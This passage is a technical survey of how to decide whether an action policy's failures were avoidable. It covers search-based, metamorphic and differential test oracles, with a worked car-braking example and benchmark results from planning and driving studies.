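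Some testers deliberately count missing information as the agent's fault. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, blame the agent whenever it fails a task that a separate planner can solve. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It made no errors on about 3,185 solvable tasks when its state description included the lava, but failed about 2,138 of them when the description left the lava out.

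This is reasonable if the tester wants to know whether the whole system is ready for use, because its designers could add the missing information. It is less useful for deciding whether to retrain the policy, since more training on the same inputs would not show the agent where the lava is in a new grid. The error count doesn't show whether missing information caused the failures, because an agent that had the information but received no penalty for entering lava failed equally often.

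### Failure alone, or any loss of reward?

A policy can reach the goal every time and still take more steps than it needs to. Steinmetz and colleagues tested a policy for Gripper, a planning task in which a robot carries balls between rooms. The policy reached the goal from every test state, so it had no bugs if only reaching the goal counts. But for about 90% of those states, they found a shorter plan than the policy's, so those states count as bugs if plan length matters too.

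Whether the policy has a bug in the car example also depends on the objective. A policy that brakes at every step from (12, 4) stops with 6 cells to spare, so it has no bug there if only crashes count. If the objective is to stop as close to the wall as possible, it has a bug, because another policy can stop with 1 cell to spare. The size of the gap between the two policies' results helps the tester decide which bugs matter, since wasting a few cells is less worrying than crashing.

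An objective that counts only failures has the opposite weakness. When Jain and colleagues decide whether a state is safe, they treat the goal only as a place where a run can end safely. A car that never leaves its parking space can therefore count as safe, and a collision on the road can count as avoidable because the car could have stayed parked. A tester can exclude such comparisons by requiring the alternative policy to also reach the goal, but must then solve a harder planning problem to confirm each bug.

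## Can search prove that a failure was avoidable?

The most direct way to prove that a failure was avoidable is to find a course of action that succeeds from the same state. If the tester has a model that predicts the possible outcomes of each action, a search program can try alternatives to what the policy did. Any alternative that succeeds is enough, even if it isn't the best one.

### Looking two steps ahead

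Steinmetz and colleagues tried this on ASNets, neural networks for planning in which one trained policy can handle many tasks of the same kind. Their Lookahead oracle tries every sequence of two actions from the state being tested, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If one of these runs reaches the goal, the two actions and the run form a plan, so the failure was avoidable.

In the car and wall example, the tested policy holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less, then brakes. From a gap of 12 at speed 4, written (12, 4), the car can be in any of four states after two steps.

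| First two actions | State reached | Tested policy from there |
|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | (4, 4) | crashes |
| hold, brake | (5, 3) | stops in time |
| brake, hold | (6, 3) | crashes |
| brake, brake | (7, 2) | stops in time |

Either of the two successful runs confirms the bug. From (13, 5), however, all four sequences end in a crash, so the oracle reports no bug. That failure was also avoidable, since a car that brakes at every step stops with 3 cells to spare. To avoid the crash, the car has to brake three times where the tested policy would hold, but the search looks only two steps ahead.

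A deeper search would catch such cases but take much longer. An ASNet typically needs at least 0.2 seconds per decision. If ten actions are available at every step, a two-step search reaches up to 100 states, and running the ASNet for 100 decisions from each one would take over half an hour in total.

The table compares the share of the policies' failures that Lookahead confirmed as avoidable with the share that were actually avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues knew the true share in the first six domains because the agent can undo the effects of any action there, so every state is solvable. They wrote an exact check for each of the other three domains.

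| Domain | Failures confirmed by Lookahead | Failures that were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 97.8% | 100% |
| Storage | 88.5% | 100% |
| Satellite | 88.2% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 65.3% | 100% |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7% | 100% |
| VisitAll | 19.8% | 100% |
| Floortile | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% |

In the last three domains, an oracle that counted every failure as a bug would have been wrong at least 95% of the time, even though the fuzzer skipped actions that led to states it could easily show were unsolvable. In the first six domains, the same oracle would have been right every time, and Lookahead would have missed up to 80% of the bugs.

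When the policy does reach the goal, the tester can still ask whether a more efficient plan exists. Steinmetz and colleagues compared Lookahead with Aras, an existing tool that tries to improve a given plan. In Gripper, Aras improved the policy's plan for 90.1% of the test states that the policy solved, and Lookahead for 15.2%. In Satellite, Lookahead improved the plan for 70.5%, and Aras for 37.4%. Nobody knows how many inefficient plans both tools missed, because computing optimal plans was infeasible in most of these domains. The released software, *Code and Benchmarks of the ICAPS'22 Paper "Debugging a Policy"* (2022), also lets the tester run an ordinary planner from the test state and compare its plan with the policy's.

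### Charging for departures from the policy

Jain and colleagues extended the search to tasks in which an action can have several outcomes. A state in such a task is safe only if some policy avoids failure whatever the outcomes, so the search has to find that policy rather than a single successful run.

They also wanted to know how much of the tested policy would have to change. They call a state *r*-safe if some policy avoids failure from it while departing from the tested policy at most *r* times in any single run. To decide this, they give every state a cost *J*:

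- *J*(*s*) = *r* + 1 if *s* is a failure.
- *J*(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal.
- Otherwise, *J*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + max over outcomes *s*′ of *J*(*s*′)].

The penalty *c*(*s*, *a*) is 0 if the tested policy would take action *a* in state *s*, and 1 if *a* departs from the policy. A failure has a penalty greater than *r*, so *s* is *r*-safe exactly when *J*(*s*) ≤ *r*. If the tester sets no limit on departures, each departure has a penalty of 0 and a failure has a penalty of 1. A state is then safe exactly when *J*(*s*) = 0.

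The right-hand side of this formula is called a Bellman operator. It takes a cost for every state and returns updated costs. The table shows the operator applied to the car with *r* = 1, so a crash costs 2.

| State | Tested policy's action | Cost of holding | Cost of braking | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | hold | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| (8, 4) | hold | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
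| (5, 3) | brake | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | brake | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

Braking once at (8, 4) is enough to avoid the failure, so both (12, 4) and (8, 4) are 1-safe. The state (13, 5) is safe but not 1-safe or 2-safe, because avoiding the failure from there takes three departures.

Some safe states are not *r*-safe for any finite *r*. Suppose a robot circles a track forever, and the tested policy would steer it off at the same bend on every lap. A safe policy has to deviate from the tested one once per lap, so the number of deviations has no limit, even though the designer would have to correct only one decision.

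### Why the costs must start from zero

Value iteration, the standard way to compute such costs, starts with a guess for every state and applies the Bellman operator until the values stop changing. The initial guess matters for this problem because the Bellman equation can have several solutions.

For example, a car at speed 0 stays where it is whatever it does, so the formula only sets the cost of this state equal to itself, which is true of any number. Suppose there is no limit on departures and value iteration starts with a cost of 1 everywhere. The stationary car keeps its cost of 1, and so does every state from which the car could have stopped. The procedure then ends at once with every state classified as unsafe.

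If all costs start at 0, they can only rise, and only a failure can make them rise. The stationary car's cost stays at 0. Jain and colleagues proved that the costs then converge to the smallest solution of the formula, which is the correct one. Many other uses of value iteration don't have this problem because they discount later costs or require the agent to reach a goal eventually. In safety testing, an agent may circle forever as long as it never fails.

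### TarjanSafe

Value iteration has to store a cost for every state of the task, including those that have nothing to do with the failure. Jain and colleagues therefore designed TarjanSafe, a backtracking search that examines states only as it needs them. Without a limit on departures, it works as follows:

1. If the state is a failure, or the search has already proved it unsafe, the answer is "unsafe". If it is a goal, or the search has already proved it safe, the answer is "safe".
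2. Otherwise, the search takes the first available action and examines each possible outcome in the same way. If one outcome is unsafe, it backs up and tries the next action.
3. If every outcome of some action is safe, the search stops there and answers "safe".
4. If no action works, it answers "unsafe" and stores this result.

The search may also return to a state that it is still examining. It provisionally treats this outcome as safe, since a run that loops forever never fails. This is wrong if the search later finds that the loop has an unavoidable exit to a failure. TarjanSafe therefore stores a "safe" result only after it has finished examining the first state of the whole group of connected loops. It identifies these groups with an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972.

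When departures are limited, the search tracks how many remain, subtracts 1 for each departure and skips any action that would exceed the limit. For each state, it stores the smallest number of remaining departures known to be enough to avoid failure from that state and the largest number known to be too few.

TarjanSafe locates faulty decisions, which take the agent from a safe state to a possibly unsafe one, by working backward through a failing run and keeping its stored results as it goes. The table shows this process for the run from (12, 4). The search always tries holding speed before braking.

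| State | What the search finds | Result | States examined for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | Both actions crash | unsafe | 1 |
| (4, 4) | Holding crashes, and braking leads to (1, 3) | unsafe | 1 |
| (8, 4) | Holding leads to (4, 4), but braking leads to (5, 3), from which the car can stop | safe | 8 |
| (12, 4) | Holding leads to (8, 4) | safe | 1 |

The result changes between (8, 4) and (4, 4), so holding speed at (8, 4) is the faulty decision. Only one of the four states required a real search.

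### How well it worked

Jain and colleagues compared TarjanSafe with value iteration and with LRTDP and LAO\*, two older algorithms that update only the states a promising policy might visit. They took up to 1,000 states from failing runs on each test problem and gave every algorithm 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state.

Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while still building the list of states. The other three algorithms decided almost all states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the fastest overall, although LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest unsafe states. Steinmetz and colleagues had needed hours to get useful results for ASNets, partly because their policies were slower, but also because avoiding failure is an easier goal than finding an efficient plan, which was their task. TarjanSafe often proved a state safe by quickly finding a loop in which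 the agent could stay forever.

Limiting the search to one or two departures confirmed far fewer bugs and was no faster at confirming them, because a search with a finite budget of departures can't use a loop that contains one. A small *r* gave negative answers sooner, but "not 1-safe" doesn't mean that the failure was unavoidable, as (13, 5) shows.

The limit can also make the search miss a faulty decision. In the run from (13, 5), the policy wrongly holds speed at the first step, after which the car can't stop in time. A search with *r* = 2 rejects the starting state, so it never finds a change from safe to unsafe.

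With no limit on departures, TarjanSafe found at least one faulty decision in 86% of the failing runs. Some or all of the other 14% may have had no faulty decision to find, since a failing run that never passes through a safe state contains none.

### Proving that no safe policy exists

To show that a failure was avoidable, a tester only has to prove that one state is safe. To locate the faulty decision, the tester must also prove that the next state is unsafe, which is usually harder.

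To prove that a state is safe, the search has to find one suitable action and check all its outcomes. To prove that a state is unsafe, it has to rule out every action by finding one bad outcome for each. Suppose the agent always has five actions with two outcomes each, and the search has to look ten steps ahead. If no state occurs twice, a proof that a safe policy exists covers 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 paths, while a proof that none exists covers 5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million. The search may also find a safe policy on its first guess, but it can't skip any action when proving that none exists.

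Stored results greatly reduce this work, and states near the end of a failing run are often so close to the failure that few alternatives remain. Still, the time and memory needed vary widely. When Cascioli and colleagues used the same analysis to repair policies, it took between 35 seconds and about an hour on most benchmarks, but it ran out of memory on the larger version of a task in which a truck can slip on ice and no safe policy exists. They also note that the analysis may never finish if there are infinitely many states, as there are when positions and speeds are continuous.

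Proving a state safe can be slow too. Schmalz and Jain constructed a task that has no failures but that TarjanSafe can't solve in a reasonable time. The agent passes through a series of layers with two states each. Every action leads to either state of the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. All the states belong to one loop, so the search can't store any of them as safe until it has finished with the start. Before that, it re-examines the same states along every path. A task with 30 layers has only 62 states but more than a billion paths.

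Schmalz and Jain's alternative, iPI, starts with a complete candidate policy and follows it to check whether it can reach a known unsafe state. It marks a state as unsafe if every action there can lead to an unsafe state, changes only the decisions this affects, and checks the policy again. Each round either determines whether failure is avoidable or marks at least one more state, so there can't be more rounds than states. On Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe and decided almost all states within a second. On a new task based on the video game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird must dodge obstacles forever, TarjanSafe's running time on safe states grew exponentially faster than iPI's.

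### Computing all the safe states at once

A tester could compute the complete set of safe states in advance instead of searching again for every failing run. For the car, the formula *v*(*v* − 1)/2 < *d* describes this set exactly. For other tasks, an algorithm can work backwards from the failures. It first marks each failure as unsafe. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. The states left unmarked are safe. The method comes from the theory of two-player games, where the second player corresponds to the opponent described earlier, who chooses the outcomes.

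The method takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the task, and that number can be very large. Schmalz and Jain tested tasks with up to 80 whole-number variables. If each can take 70 values, there are about 10¹⁴⁷ possible states, and a simple condition such as "the truck is past the end of the line" describes an enormous number of failures. The algorithm ran out of memory while listing these failures. In their technical report, they also tried binary decision diagrams, which can represent a large set of states compactly, but the diagrams became too large after a few steps backwards.

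On smaller models, exact methods can determine more than whether a state is safe. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a written model, to find the value of every state and rank the actions available in each. The paper tests a language model that explains a policy's decisions, but the same values would also show whether a better action was available before a failure.

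*Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) uses a model to rank states by how much the decision there affects safety, and tests the policy in the highest-ranked states first. It also keeps a pessimistic estimate of how safe the policy is. If the estimate meets the safety requirement from a given state, this proves the policy safe from that state, provided the model is correct.

### Searching in a simulator

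All these proofs need a written model of the task, and they apply to the real system only as far as that model is accurate. A driving simulator such as CARLA comes with no such model, but a tester can still replay a scene with different actions and search for a run that succeeds. Finding one shows that the failure was avoidable. If the search finds none, a successful run may still exist.

The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that most studies recorded failures without considering whether the car could have avoided them. An exception is *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), in which Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues searched for collisions at simulated intersections with varied traffic. They developed methods to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones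 so that developers could concentrate on defects in the car's planning software.

*Simulation and Learning for Urban Mobility* (2019) replaces the search with an expert algorithm that estimates the chance of a collision along the car's predicted path and proposes a velocity that lowers it. After a crash, the method looks for the last state in the run from which the expert could still have avoided the collision. This is close to locating the faulty decision, but the result depends on how good the expert is. For the run from (12, 4), an expert that brakes immediately gives (8, 4), which is correct. An expert that takes one step to react can't avoid the crash if it takes over at (8, 4), so the method would give (12, 4) and point to a decision that did no harm.

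A still cheaper approach is to apply a rule to the recorded run. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions in CARLA, counts a collision as avoidable if at least one of two conditions held at some sampled moment shortly before it:

- The car had at least 5 metres of space to the side.
- The space ahead was greater than *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres, where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s².

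At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the second condition requires about 32 metres. By this rule, 39.8% of the collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in traffic software drove the car, and 84.1% when a learned driving policy did. These figures are estimates, because the rule never tests the alternative. Five metres of free space doesn't help if the car can't reach it in time, and another vehicle may pull into the space ahead. *Teach-to-Crash* therefore treats the result as a proxy for whether a failure is worth a developer's attention.

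### Outcomes that almost never happen

Jain and colleagues' search assumes the worst outcome at every step, however improbable, so it can give a misleading answer even with a perfect model.

As the earlier example showed, no state with a moving car is safe if the brakes can fail. A parked car, however, is certain not to crash. If the car starts parked, the search would therefore report the decision to start driving as faulty for any policy that ever drives. A tester could remove brake failures from the model before searching, but the result would apply only to runs in which the brakes work.

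## Can the policy be checked against itself on an easier version of the situation?

A tester can sometimes show that a failure was avoidable without searching for a safer run. Suppose a driving policy gets through heavy traffic safely, but crashes when the tester removes one of the cars ahead. The situation with fewer cars is no harder than the original, so there must have been a safe way through it.

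Eniser and colleagues turned this observation into a test oracle and built a tool called π-fuzz around it. The oracle uses a metamorphic relation, which links the correct results on two inputs. Earlier relations for driving networks came from rules about single actions, such as slowing down by 25% in rain. The π-fuzz relation compares whole runs, and the tester only needs to know which of two situations is easier.

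A state *t* relaxes a state *s* if *t* is at least as easy, meaning that for every policy there is another that succeeds from *t* whenever the first would succeed from *s* under the same random events. When nothing in the environment is random, a policy that succeeds from *s* shows that success is possible from *s*, and therefore also from *t*. If the same policy fails from *t*, the failure was avoidable and *t* is a bug state.

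### A hit and a miss

In the car-and-wall example, the tested policy holds its speed until the gap is 5 or less, then brakes. At the same speed, a larger gap is never harder, because the same actions keep the car further from the wall at every step.

From a gap of 5 at speed 3, written (5, 3), the policy brakes at once and stops with 2 cells to spare. From (6, 3), it holds its speed for one step, which leaves a gap of 3, and then hits the wall. The policy crashes from the easier state, so (6, 3) is a bug state. The same comparison shows that (9, 3) is also a bug state, because the policy holds its speed there too and reaches (6, 3).

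The method misses the bug at (12, 4). To confirm it, the tester would need a harder state, with a gap of at most 12 and a speed of at least 4, from which the policy succeeds. No such state exists, because the policy always brakes too late at speed 4 and does worse at higher speeds. In general, the method can't confirm a bug if the policy also fails from every harder state.

### When the environment is random

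If the environment is random, the policy may have succeeded from the harder state by luck. The tester can then compare failure probabilities. Let F(π, *s*) be the probability that the tested policy fails from *s*, and F∗(*s*) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If *t* relaxes *s* and the tested policy fails more often from *t*, then

F∗(*t*) ≤ F∗(*s*) ≤ F(π, *s*) < F(π, *t*).

The first step holds because *t* is at least as easy, and the second because no policy can have a failure probability below the lowest achievable one. The tester can therefore conclude, without computing F∗, that some policy fails less often from *t* than the tested one does.

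The other option is to give both runs the same random seed. If the policy succeeds from *s* and fails from *t*, the failure is a seed-bug, because by the definition of a relaxation, some policy would have succeeded from *t* with that seed.

### What π-fuzz found

π-fuzz generates its test states by random walks. Each walk starts from a stored state 80% of the time and from a fresh initial state otherwise. The tool stores the state where the walk ends if it is far enough from all the others. In 20% of walks it samples actions from the tested policy, because purely random actions can quickly lead to hopeless states.

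Eniser and colleagues tested policies for three games and designed the relaxations by hand.

| Game | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance |
| Lunar Lander | Lower the ground | Raise the ground, up to a safe height |
| BipedalWalker | Make the ground smoother | Make the ground rougher |

The changes have to be small. A policy that fails from a test state will probably also fail from a much harder one, and a policy that succeeds will probably also succeed from a much easier one, so the comparison would show nothing. π-fuzz therefore makes only one change at a time and tries up to 500 changed versions of each test state.

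It can use these versions in four ways:

- **Probability oracle:** It runs the policy repeatedly from the test state and from harder versions. It reports a bug if the policy fails less often from a harder version.
- **Seed oracle:** If the policy fails from the test state, it tries harder versions with the same seed. It reports a seed-bug if the policy succeeds from one of them.
- **Extended seed oracle:** If the policy succeeds from the test state, it tries easier versions with the same seed and reports each one from which the policy fails.
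- **Filtered oracle:** It runs the seed oracle first, then compares failure probabilities for the pair of states that the seed oracle found.

In Highway, the probability oracle reported an average of about 553 bugs per campaign, compared with 589 by exact calculation. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), the first author's doctoral thesis, includes a later version of the experiments, with 631.6 reports and 650.1 true bugs, a ratio of about 97%. The seed oracle found 73.5 of 82.0 seed-bugs.

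The thesis also compares the seed oracle with a simple rule that whatever worked in the harder version should work in the easier one. The rule reports a bug if the policy's first action differs between the two. It found only 38.5 of the seed-bugs in Highway, because a policy can start with the same action and make its mistake later.

In Highway, the probability oracle took about 10 seconds per test state, while the seed oracle took 0.4 seconds. The extended seed oracle reported about 16,000 failures in Highway and 17,000 in Lunar Lander. But this oracle can report hundreds of slightly different versions of one test state, so many of these failures may show the same weakness.

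Requiring varied test states slowed the search. In Lunar Lander, π-fuzz took 82 seconds on average to find a new state that was far enough from the others, compared with a few thousandths of a second without this requirement. The seed oracle confirmed 34.6 bugs with the requirement and 261.0 without it, although the smaller set was more varied. Sampling some actions from the policy helped in both cases, raising the number of bugs from 15.3 to 34.6 when varied states were required.

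### Deriving "easier" from a model

Hand-made relaxations take work for every new task, and the tester may get them wrong. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) derive them automatically for planning tasks that have a written model. They use simulation relations, in which state *t* simulates state *s* if every action available in *s* is also available in *t* and leads from *t* to a state that simulates the one it leads to from *s*. For example, (6, 3) simulates (5, 3) because the car can take the same actions in both and always ends up one cell further from the wall when it starts from (6, 3).

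Eisenhut and colleagues also count needlessly expensive plans as bugs, so they need to know how much easier one state is than another. A dominance function D gives a guaranteed bound on this difference:

D(*s*, *t*) ≤ *h*∗(*s*) − *h*∗(*t*),

where *h*∗ is the cost of the cheapest plan. The policy's own plan from *s*, with cost *c*(*s*), can't be cheaper than *h*∗(*s*). It follows that

*h*∗(*t*) ≤ *c*(*s*) − D(*s*, *t*).

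If the policy's plan from *t* costs more than the right-hand side, *t* is a bug state. The table applies this to a case where the policy's plan from *s* costs 10.

| D(*s*, *t*) | Meaning | Policy's cost from *t* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *t* is no harder than *s* | 12 | Bug: a plan of cost 10 or less exists |
| 3 | *t* is at least 3 cheaper | 10 | Bug: a plan of cost 7 or less exists |
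| −2 | *t* is at most 2 more expensive | 13 | Bug: a plan of cost 12 or less exists |
| −2 | *t* is at most 2 more expensive | 12 | Undecided |

The second and third rows go beyond the original method. In the second row, the policy does equally well from both states, and in the third, *t* may even be the harder one.

Computing the largest valid D would mean solving the task optimally, so the method instead splits the task's variables into groups and analyses each group separately, once per task. The bound for two complete states is the sum of the groups' bounds. In a delivery task, for instance, *t* might have one package closer to its destination and another further away. If the first contributes 3 and the second −2, *t* is at least 1 closer to the goal. If the method finds no bound for one of the groups, it can't compare the two states.

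### Two ways to use the relation

State-morphing oracles, the first family, work much like π-fuzz. They change one variable of the test state at a time, keep the resulting states for which D gives a bound, and run the policy from up to ten of them. They stop each run once the plan's cost is too high to reveal a bug. Even so, the extra runs are slow with the ASNet policies that Eisenhut and colleagues tested.

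Their second family, bound-maintenance oracles, reuses existing runs. For each state encountered, such an oracle stores an upper bound on the cost of an optimal plan, initially taken from the policy's own plan. The oracle then compares states in both directions and lowers a bound whenever the relation allows it. A bound below the cost of the policy's own plan confirms a bug. One new run can thus reveal bugs in states checked earlier, including those that led to a newly confirmed bug state.

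The bounds can also come from a search, which is useful in the car example. From (12, 4), braking once leads to (9, 3), which is easier than (5, 3). The policy stops safely from (5, 3), so the car could also have stopped from (9, 3), and the crash from (12, 4) was avoidable. Braking twice from (13, 5) leads to (6, 3), which is also easier than (5, 3). The Lookahead oracle in the previous section missed this bug because it ran the policy from (6, 3), where the policy crashes.

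Eisenhut and colleagues compared their oracles with search-based ones on the planning benchmarks that Steinmetz and colleagues had used. For six of the nine domains, the table gives the percentage of test states that each oracle confirmed as bugs. The search-based oracle runs Aras, the plan-improvement tool, if the policy reached the goal, and a fast planner otherwise. The combined oracle adds stored bounds and a search of up to 100 states to the search-based one.

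| Domain | State-morphing | Stored bounds, no search | Stored bounds, search of up to 1,000 states | Search-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

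In these domains, the search-based oracle always confirmed at least as many bugs as the metamorphic ones. The main advantage of stored bounds was speed. In Transport and two other domains, the search-based oracles that eventually found more bugs needed over half an hour to catch up. The combined oracle did at least as well as both of its parts in all nine domains, and better in five.

### When the relation does not hold

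A metamorphic oracle reports a false bug in the policy if the supposedly easier state is harder. The same problem occurs in ordinary software testing. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a small calculator with the relation that multiplying both inputs by a number greater than 1 should increase their sum. The calculator was correct, but about 1% of the tests violated the relation because both inputs were 0. They note that people must still decide manually whether the program or the relation is at fault.

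Language models that write relations make similar mistakes. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation for a parser of YAML, a text format for configuration files. The relation holds only if extra spaces at the end of a file never change the result, but in some blocks of text they do. ChatGPT's repair of the relation removed the kind of false alarm shown in the examples it was given, but others remained.

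The relation is easy to justify in Highway because the other drivers never change lane or speed, so decisions that avoided all the cars will still work if one of them is removed. If the other drivers reacted to each other, removing a slow car could allow a faster one behind it to reach the tested car. Even with a fixed seed, the two runs can have different random events. If a simulator draws random numbers for one car after another, removing a car may change what happens to all the rest.

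The relations for the other two games are less certain. Enişer argues that the same decisions would also work in the easier versions. But in Lunar Lander, a landing timed for high ground would leave the craft in the air above lower ground, where the policy would need to make further decisions. The craft can probably still land, but nobody has proved this for every case.

Gross and colleagues applied the method to Cart-Pole and found over 100 bugs. To make a state easier, they reduced the pole's angle, which is reasonable when the pole is almost still. But if the pole leans right while swinging quickly to the left, a smaller angle can make the state harder, because the pole passes the vertical sooner and has more time to fall on the other side.

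A relation that compares similar states is harder still to justify. In the car example, the best policy stops from (7, 4) and crashes from (6, 4), so a rule that similar starts should give similar results would wrongly fail even a perfect policy. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses nine relations with thresholds for how much two runs may differ. It trains the thresholds to give no false alarms on the original agent, which assumes that this agent is correct. The method is therefore suited to checking whether a later version has become worse, but it can't show whether the original agent was at fault.

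Eisenhut and colleagues derive the relation from a written model instead of guessing it, so it is certain to hold in the model. It also holds in the real system if the model is accurate.

### Too few runs

The probability oracle can also raise false alarms when the relation is valid. The proof applies to true failure probabilities, but π-fuzz estimates them from 50 runs per state in the first experiments and 30 in the later ones. It may then compare one test state with up to 500 harder versions.

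Suppose that even the best policy fails in 10% of runs from the test state, and the tested policy also fails in 10%, so the state is not a bug. Suppose also that the tested policy fails in 15% of runs from each harder version of that state.

- In 30 runs from the test state, the policy fails at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.
- In 30 runs from one harder version, it never fails with a probability of 0.85³⁰, or about 0.8%.
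- Among 500 harder versions, about four will therefore show no failures at all.

The oracle reports a bug as soon as one harder version has a lower measured failure rate, so here it would almost certainly report a false bug. Enişer leaves confidence bounds for these estimates to future work. The 97% in Highway also assumes that all the reported bugs were real, which the proof guarantees only if the probabilities are exact. A simple safeguard would be to rerun the policy from the reported pair of states with new seeds.

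The filtered oracle is less exposed to this problem because it compares failure rates for only one pair of states. If both states were equally risky, the harder one would have the lower measured failure rate less than half the time. The comparison confirmed nearly all the seed-bugs in Lunar Lander, which is good evidence that most were real bugs rather than bad luck, provided the relation holds.

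### Relations too weak to reveal anything

Gross and colleagues point out that many metamorphic relations are valid but too weak to reveal faults. The comparison may concern something trivial, or allow so much difference that a bad policy passes. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) measured how many bugs the automatic relations reveal without any search. For states from which the policy didn't reach the goal, the table gives the percentage that each oracle confirmed as bugs. The combined oracle again adds a short search and the search-based oracle.

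| Domain | Comparison of states only | Search-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 91.5 | 64.9 | 98.6 |
| Rovers | 49.7 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| Satellite | 10.8 | 64.6 | 96.9 |
| Sokoban | 10.5 | 60.1 | 73.2 |
| Blocksworld | 5.3 | 27.3 | 48.1 |
| Spanner | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Floortile | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Childsnack | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In Satellite and Blocksworld, the combined oracle confirmed more bugs than the other two oracles' counts added together. But where the policy did reach the goal, comparing states was usually a poor way to find wasteful plans. In Blocksworld and Ferry, a task of moving cars by boat, it revealed a less wasteful plan for only 0.3% of the states. It did better than the search-based oracle in just one of ten domains, Miconic, a task of moving passengers by lift.

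A policy can pass this comparison and still be wrong, because it may fail from both states or waste the same amount in both. In a test of language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that about 27% of comparisons passed even though the model's original answer was wrong.

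## Can another policy serve as the oracle?

A differential oracle compares two policies in the same situation, whereas the metamorphic oracles in the previous section compare one policy's runs from two situations. If the tested policy fails and another policy succeeds from the same start, the failure was avoidable. The tester needs only a second policy as a reference, not a written model of the task or a way to rank situations by difficulty.

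Let *x* be a test case that fixes the starting state and every random event, π the tested policy and ρ the reference policy. A failed run has TC = 1, so the oracle reports a bug when

TC(exec(*x*, π)) = 1 and TC(exec(*x*, ρ)) = 0.

In the car and wall example, the tested policy starts braking at a gap of 5 or less. Suppose the reference policy starts braking at a gap of 8 or less.

| Start | Tested policy | Reference policy | Verdict | Avoidable? |
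|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | crashes | stops in time | bug | yes |
| (13, 5) | crashes | crashes | undecided | yes |
| (6, 4) | crashes | crashes | undecided | no |

The reference policy avoids the crash from (12, 4), which proves that the crash was avoidable. Its failure from the other two starts doesn't prove that those crashes were unavoidable. From (13, 5), for example, both policies hold their speed, but a car that brakes at every step stops safely. A failure of both policies would prove a crash unavoidable only if the reference were the best possible policy, and nobody has such a policy for realistic tasks.

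### A validation policy for each task

Kang and colleagues used this oracle to filter the crashes in their comparison of fuzzers. For each task, their validation policy was the independently trained policy that failed least often on random tests. They counted a crash only if the validation policy completed the task from the same start.

| Task | Tested policy | Failure rate | Validation policy | Failure rate |
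|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Deep Q-Network | 1.1% | PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | Truncated Quantile Critics | 1.6% | SAC | 0% |
| CARLA | Roach | 7.2% | CaRL | 2.5% |

The names in the first two rows are training algorithms, while Roach and CaRL are driving agents. The validation policy has to finish the task, so a car that avoids a collision by staying parked doesn't count as a success.

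Kang and colleagues do not report how many crashes this check removed, but the CARLA failure rates give a range for random tests. In 10,000 random tests, Roach would fail about 720 and CaRL about 250. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about 18, and the check would remove 2.5% of Roach's crashes. If CaRL failed only where Roach also failed, the check would remove all 250, or 35%. The true figure is probably well above 2.5%, since a start that is hard for one policy tends to be hard for another.

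A measured rate of 0% also leaves some room for shared failures. If it was measured over 1,000 runs, as the tested policies' rates were, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which for MountainCar is about a quarter of the tested policy's failure rate.

### Shared weaknesses on hard tests

The validation policy's failure rate on random tests is a poor guide to its failure rate on the tests a fuzzer picks, because the fuzzer searches for hard ones. Suppose 5% of random starts are hard, and one in five of those is impossible for any policy. The tested policy fails from 80% of the hard starts and about 3.4% of the easy ones. The validation policy fails from half of the hard starts and none of the easy ones. The tested policy also fails from every start where the validation policy fails. The table compares random testing with a fuzzer that draws half its tests from the hard starts.

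| | 1,000 random tests | 1,000 fuzzer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard starts | 50 | 500 |
| Impossible starts | 10 | 100 |
| Tested policy fails | 72 | 417 |
| Validation policy fails | 25 | 250 |
| Crashes counted as bugs | 47 | 167 |
| Avoidable crashes not counted | 15 | 150 |

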